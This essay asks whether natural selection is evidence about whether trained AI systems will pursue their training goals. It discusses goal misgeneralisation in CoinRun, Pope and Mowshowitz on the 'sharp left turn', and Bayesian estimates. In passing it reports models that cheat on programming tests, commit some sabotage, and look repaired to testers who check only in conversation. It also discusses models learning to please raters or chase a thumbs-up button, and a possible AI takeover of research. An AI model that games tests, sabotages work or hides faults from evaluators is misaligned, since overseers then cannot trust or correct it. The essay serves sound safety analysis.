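| CoinRun | An agent that gets the coin | Reaching the coin, always on the right | An agent that goes right |
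| Anthropic's programming tasks | Working programs | Passing the tests | Cheating and some sabotage |
| The same tasks, with cheating permitted | Working programs | Passing the tests | Cheating, much less of the rest |

A selector's goal doesn't prevent divergence. In the 2013 quail experiment, the breeders of both lines wanted the same thing equally strongly, but the result depended on which birds shared a cage. A goal affects an animal or a model only through what people measure, the conditions in which they measure it, and what they change afterwards.

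Having a goal helps most with the last of these. Muir had a reason to care that his hens were dying, so he looked for a way to stop it. Natural selection would have kept favouring the hens that left the most offspring, whatever happened in the cage as a whole. Most of the failures in the table became less severe once someone noticed them and changed the criterion or the conditions. This is good evidence for Christiano's view that breeding supports a more tentative conclusion than natural selection does.

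However, the breeders Christiano imagines are careful, clever and apparently free of other pressures. Actual breeders heard pugs struggling to breathe and kept breeding them, and the pig industry wants to know whether gentler sows will be profitable. A developer racing a competitor may be more like these actual breeders than the ones Christiano imagines.

To correct a fault, a person also has to be able to see it. A quail that bullies its cage mates doesn't know that anyone is weighing the birds, so a better measurement will reveal the bullying. Anthropic's model could reason about the people evaluating it, and conversational training made it look repaired to anyone who tested it only in conversation. Those testers would have missed the sabotage and had reason to think they had fixed the model.

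## What follows if gradient descent is goal-directed and selection is not?

Suppose gradient descent has a goal and natural selection does not. The cybernetic tests don't support such a clean split, but someone might still accept it because engineers write down a loss and can keep it fixed, while nobody wrote down fitness. The split seems to lead to two opposite conclusions about what trained AI systems will want.

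The optimistic conclusion is that humans are a poor guide to AI. If selection had no goal, it is not surprising that humans ended up with many different motives. A process that pushes steadily towards one stated target should produce systems that stay much closer to it. Sotala similarly expects an AI trained on a constant criterion to stick to it better than humans stuck to fitness.

The pessimistic conclusion is that the goal belongs to the training and not to the model. Developers run the code for the loss only during training, and the model works the same if they delete it afterwards. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), an introduction to the field, explains why this might matter. A model that has to deal with many situations may do better by planning than by memorizing an answer for each one. If it does plan, its objective may differ from the one in the training code, since the two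 only have to agree on the training data. An image classifier can learn that white animals are dogs if that rule works on its training pictures. The same text gives humans as a famous example.

Both conclusions depend on inferring something about a product from a fact about the process that made it. One way to test this inference is to change only whether the process has an explicit objective.

### Two runs with the same updates

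In the comments on *There are meaningful distinctions between evolution and other processes*, the critic who had raised AlphaZero also suggested a test of this kind, in which two teams train the same language model. Team A uses an ordinary program whose explicit objective is to lower the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts the next word. Team B uses hardware that makes exactly the same changes to the weights without calculating the objective. The critic asked why anyone would care about the difference, since the process and the results would be the same.

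The one-weight network was a small example, since a line of code that leaves out the squared error produced the same training run. If both versions start with a weight of 1 and stop after four steps, their weights are both about 2.74. For an input of 5, which was not in the training data, both then output about 13.7.

The same is true of a model with billions of weights. Two models with identical weights will respond identically to any input, however unlike the training data. If Team A's model would run past the coin, so would Team B's. An explicit objective therefore can't by itself make a model more or less likely to want what its developers trained it for.

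Fowler replied that Team B's hardware would probably be wildly inefficient, like replacing a search with a gigantic table of precomputed answers. The commenter's one-line program for 1/√x is a counterexample, since it runs very fast without evaluating its objective. But efficiency doesn't matter here, because Team B would still end up with Team A's model even if it needed a thousand years.

The two models have almost the same history, since each weight changed at the same step, by the same amount, in response to the same data. So there is little reason to ascribe different goals to them even if what a thing is for depends on its history, as in the account of functions on which hearts are for pumping because pumping is how they spread. A philosopher who still ascribed different goals to the models would have to accept that the difference could never appear in their behavior.

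An explicit objective still helps developers monitor training and correct faults. But once Team A intervenes, the two runs no longer make the same updates, so this benefit comes from having developers.

Training networks by random mutation is a partial real-life parallel. A program makes small random changes to the weights and keeps or rejects them according to their effect on the loss. *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent* (Whitelam, Selin and colleagues, 2020) shows mathematically that, as the mutations become very small, this method is equivalent to gradient descent with random noise added. Averaged over many runs, it is equivalent to gradient descent without the noise. In the paper's simulations, the correspondence also appeared with mutations that were not vanishingly small, in both shallow and deep networks.

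When Whitelam and colleagues applied mutation and selection to a network's weights, with a fixed loss, the result was close to gradient descent. This isn't quite the case of the two teams, because single runs differ and the mutating program uses the loss. But it counts against another explanation of why humans diverged from fitness, which is that selection keeps and discards variants while gradient descent follows a slope. If evolution is a bad guide to training, the reason is probably what selection was changing and under what conditions.

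The test rules out both conclusions in their original form. The optimist has to identify some advantage of training other than an explicit objective. The pessimist can't blame the objective being in the code, because Team B's code doesn't contain it and the resulting model is no better or worse. The pessimist can still say that a model only has to do well on its training data, but that applies equally to both teams, and it would apply to evolution even if selection had a goal.

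### What can change the result

Unlike explicitness, the stability of the criterion affects the weights. If the right answer to an input of 2 changes from 6 to 2 halfway through training, both teams' weights reverse direction and move toward 1. A mind that developed under a changing criterion might have motives left over from several stages.

But a stable criterion isn't enough to produce the intended goal. In the CoinRun experiment, the reward never changed, and the agents still learned to move right. It is also doubtful that evolution was less stable in the relevant way. Another commenter on Fowler's post compared reproductive success to a fixed cost function and changes in the environment to changes in the training data. On that description, selection applied one criterion to varied data, and developers vary their data on purpose.

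The amount of feedback is a clearer difference. The optimist in *The Standard Analogy* argues that human desires are only loosely connected to fitness because rewards were sparse, since the easiest way to leave copies of one's genes depended on many accidents of the ancestral environment. Pope assumes that a brain makes at least two updates per second, or about 1.2 billion in 20 years. Selection responds to all of that learning only through its effect on the number of descendants. By contrast, a language model in its first stage of training gets a correction for every word it predicts.

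The contrast between gradient descent and natural selection is smaller in later stages of training. When DeepSeek trained R1-Zero on mathematics, the model could write thousands of words of reasoning and get a single score for whether its final answer was correct.

More feedback also helps only if it distinguishes the goal that developers want from others. Sam Marks, an AI safety researcher, agrees that evolution is a misleading analogy for many parts of the problem. But in a comment on *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose* (Byrnes, 2023), he worries about the gap between what looks good to human evaluators and what they actually want. If, in 5% of cases, raters are fooled by a wrong answer that looks right and mark down the correct one, a model that aims to please them will outscore a model that aims to be correct by 5 marks in 100, or 500 in 10,000. Extra feedback then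 makes it more certain that training will favour the wrong model.

Marks also describes a case where feedback can't determine which of two things a model learns to value. If people press a thumbs-up button whenever they are happy with a model, and never otherwise, the model might come to value either their happiness or the pressing of the button. A billion more examples of the same kind would be consistent with both values.

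The remaining difference is that gradient descent changes a network directly, while selection changes a genome that builds a brain, which then learns. Pope's earlier post, *Evolution is a bad analogy for AGI*, argues that human learning and the brain's reward circuitry are more relevant than evolution for understanding how values arise from training. On this view, a child who enjoys sweets and comes to value them is closer to a model in training than a species is. Nora Belrose, who has written with Pope, similarly replies to Byrnes that developers update the network's own circuitry, and she expects this to remain true of very different kinds of AI.

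This difference may also affect which motives are easy to produce. A participant in the discussion *Does evolution ~= AI have predictive power apart from doom?* points out that a small mutation can alter a protein and, through a long chain of effects, change a brain so that an animal finds its competitors' young appetizing. Gradient descent favours short computations that the training data point to. So a strange motive might be easy to produce in an animal and very hard to produce in a network, or the other way round.

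Of the three differences, this one seems to explain the most about why humans don't pursue fitness. But direct updates may still not instil the intended goal, because gradient descent changes whichever weights reduce the loss, and no group of weights is labelled as the model's values. For example, training won't correct an agent that seeks red things instead of doors as long as every door is red, even though it can change any part of the agent's network.

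In *The Standard Analogy*, the pessimist sensibly holds that such predictions depend on the training cases, the new cases and the method of search. For example, he guesses that the shortest program that does clock arithmetic correctly for every input up to a googol (1 followed by 100 zeros) would also work for larger inputs. Clock arithmetic starts again from zero after reaching a fixed number. He won't extend his guess to other combinations of training cases, new cases and search method. The optimist largely accepts this and thinks people can learn to make such predictions for neural networks. Neither of them needs to know whether the search has a goal.

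### The car maker with landmines for hubcaps

Pope published his main case against the analogy in April 2023. He argued mainly against the "sharp left turn", especially the idea that because human abilities suddenly shot ahead of anything evolution had produced before, AI abilities will do the same during training.

His explanation of the human jump builds on his point that what animals learn dies with them. Human culture began to pass some of that learning on. Even if only one part in 10,000 survives, Pope calculates, 1.2 billion updates per generation leave about 120,000, compared with a single step of biological evolution. So culture advances roughly 100,000 times faster. (Other animals also learn from their elders, so Pope somewhat overstates how much evolution wasted.)

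AI developers already put most of their computing power into training one large model, so Pope concludes that AI has no comparable amount of wasted learning that a new process could put to use.

Pope illustrates the general lesson with a story about cars. Some engineers are trying to build reliable cars, and someone warns them that their cars may explode, because those of an earlier manufacturer, EVO-Inc., did. The engineers find that insane space clowns ran EVO-Inc. and used armed landmines as hubcaps. Other manufacturers can avoid this very easily, so Pope thinks they have almost nothing to learn from EVO-Inc.'s explosions. If they relied on its crash data, they might even put armour between the driver and the wheels and neglect the fuel tank.

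To get a jump for the same reasons as the human one, he says, an AI developer would have to do three things:

- deliberately build a second learner inside the training process, with an objective that doesn't mention human values
- give this inner learner about a billion times as much optimization as the outer process
- let it run without supervision

Researchers have tried training a learner inside a learner, but on a far smaller scale. One method that Pope mentions used 10 to 40 times as much computing power on the inner learner as on the outer one, and later work got about the same performance with almost none of the inner learning.

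Pope makes a parallel argument about motives. He describes ancestral and modern humans as different training runs on different data, since a person living today did not grow up on the savannah and then move to a city. This contradicts the common description of humans as a system that evolution trained in one environment and then released into another. Differences between ancestral and modern humans therefore don't show how one trained system behaves when its surroundings change.

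This is true of most people most of the time, but the contraceptive pill is an awkward case. It went on sale in the United States in 1960, and many of the women who took it had grown up without it. Pope would point out that they were still learning as adults, but having a new option seems to explain what they did better than a different upbringing does.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes commentary on AI, replied in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* after Pope's essay won first prize in an Open Philanthropy contest. He thinks Pope's standard would rule out most arguments from past cases, because the mechanism in a past case nearly always differs somehow. He also doesn't think the conditions on Pope's list are necessary. An inner learner might arise without anyone intending it, and it might only have to be better than the outer process, not a billion times stronger.

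These complaints about the list are partly beside the point, since Pope was listing what would repeat the human jump for the same reasons, not every way AI training could go wrong. Mowshowitz's better point is that Pope's account of motives isn't very comforting. If what people value depends heavily on the data and conditions they learn from, the same may be true of AI, and developers keep changing AI's data and training conditions. That is a reason to study training closely, but it isn't a reason to expect AI to repeat what happened to humans.

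Mowshowitz also finds a lesson in EVO-Inc., the company that used landmines as hubcaps. If it had come to dominate the car market, he says, people would have learned something valuable about whether to trust corporations to notice obvious dangers. Pope never said that EVO-Inc. was successful, but Mowshowitz's addition helps show when an outcome in one case is evidence about another. It is evidence if some cause might be at work in both cases and the outcome would have been less likely without that cause. Landmines explain the explosions completely, so the explosions are no evidence about fuel tanks. But landmines don't explain why customers kept buying the cars, and the next manufacturer may have the same customers.

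Mowshowitz's main argument relies on a hypothetical history in which civilization developed gradually over millions of years and humans consciously tried to maximize their genetic fitness. He thinks it would be crazy not to expect something different from AI in that case. If he is right, the history that actually happened must also be evidence about what to expect from AI.

### How far to move from even odds

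An example with invented probabilities shows how Mowshowitz could be right about this and the evidence still be very weak. Say that training "diverges" if it generally produces AI systems that want something other than what they were trained on, and that someone starts by giving this a probability of 50%. Suppose that human divergence from fitness had a probability of 0.9 if training diverges too, and 0.3 if it doesn't. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that training diverges, now that we know humans did:

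(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.45 / 0.60 = 75%

Now suppose that selection's criterion was so unstable that humans would probably have diverged anyway. The 0.3 might then rise to 0.8:

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.45 / 0.85 ≈ 53%

The human case now adds 3 percentage points, down from 25. The same method can also be applied to Mowshowitz's imaginary history, in which humans pursued fitness.

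| Probability of human divergence if training does not diverge | Estimate for AI, since humans diverged | Estimate for AI if humans had pursued fitness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 75% | 12.5% |
| 0.8 | 53% | 33% |
| 0.9 | 50% | 50% |

With a probability of 0.8, a world of fitness-maximizing humans would have lowered the estimate from 50% to 33%. That is a large change, so the human case could have been informative. But the result we got was unsurprising, and it barely raises the estimate. Mowshowitz's argument establishes that the human case is some evidence, but not that it is much. The bottom row is close to Pope's position. He calls human misalignment with fitness "an easily predicted consequence" of how evolution works, whatever happens in AI training, and an outcome that was equally likely either way shouldn't change the estimate.

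Much therefore depends on whether 0.3 or 0.8 is more realistic, and on why. Selection's lack of a goal is not itself a reason to choose the higher number. If Mother Nature had badly wanted humans to care about fitness, but could only edit their genomes and learned once per generation how many descendants each person had, she would have faced almost all of selection's difficulties. Humans might well have turned out the same.

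An unstable selection criterion would be a reason to think that humans would have diverged from it anyway, but the criterion probably wasn't unstable. Better reasons are that feedback from selection was sparse and that selection shaped humans indirectly, through the genome. A critic who wants to weaken the human case should therefore rely on these two reasons, and can do so without denying that selection has a goal.

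The result also depends on the starting estimate. Someone who starts at 20%, perhaps because the feedback in AI training seems reassuringly detailed, ends up at 43% if the probability is 0.3 and at 22% if it is 0.8.

The human case can also add less when we already have direct knowledge of AI. In the discussion *Does evolution ~= AI have predictive power apart from doom?*, one participant lists patterns that evolution and machine learning share. A species adapted to one niche does badly elsewhere, just as a model that overfits its training set does badly on other data. Species lose organs they no longer use, and models trained on a new task often lose skills from the old one.

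A sceptic there objects that people noticed these parallels after the fact, and that anyone who knows a little about neural networks can make better predictions without evolution. The sceptic prefers the brain as an analogy because it has inspired designs that worked, such as convolutional networks for images. A third participant doubts that researchers know enough yet to drop the evolutionary comparison. The sceptic is surely right about questions that experiments can answer, such as what an agent does when the coin moves. It is harder to test how a system would behave with far more power than people have, so the analogy can contribute more there, but for the same reason nobody can check whether it is accurate.

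### The effect on each version of the argument

The existence claim doesn't assume that selection has a goal, so it still holds if gradient descent is goal-directed and selection is not. The example of the two teams shows that adding an explicit objective to a process need not change the product at all, and CoinRun is an actual case of divergence from a written objective. Both are reasons not to restrict the claim to processes without goals, as a critic could try to do by arguing that humans establish it only for those processes.

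The difference between gradient descent and selection is mildly useful to people who use evolution to find possible mechanisms of misalignment. It suggests looking for motives left over from an earlier criterion, for instance after developers have replaced a reward model, and being cautious about mechanisms that depend on how evolution works. Unlike Soares's apes, which had no concept of fitness, a language model has read a great deal about what people want before its developers start to reward it. This removes one obstacle to its learning to want the same things, though it has probably also read about thumbs-up buttons and could learn to pursue those instead.

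If the split verdict means that humans would probably have diverged anyway, the forecast that AI systems will diverge badly loses the most support. But its defenders also argue on theoretical grounds, without relying on natural selection, that nothing in training corrects a goal that fits the training cases and diverges elsewhere. Weak evidence for divergence is also not evidence against it. At 53%, the person in the example has learned very little and still has no reason to expect AI systems to want what their developers trained them for.

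Pope's explanation of the human jump affects how suddenly we should expect trouble to arrive. He allows that AI could still advance quickly, either by contributing to AI research or by seeking out its own training data, but he expects less abrupt progress and more chances to experiment. Mowshowitz thinks both routes closely resemble what humans did with culture, and that a takeover of research by fast AI systems would be sharp enough to worry about. If Pope is right, developers could still train a model with the wrong motives, but they will have more time to find it.
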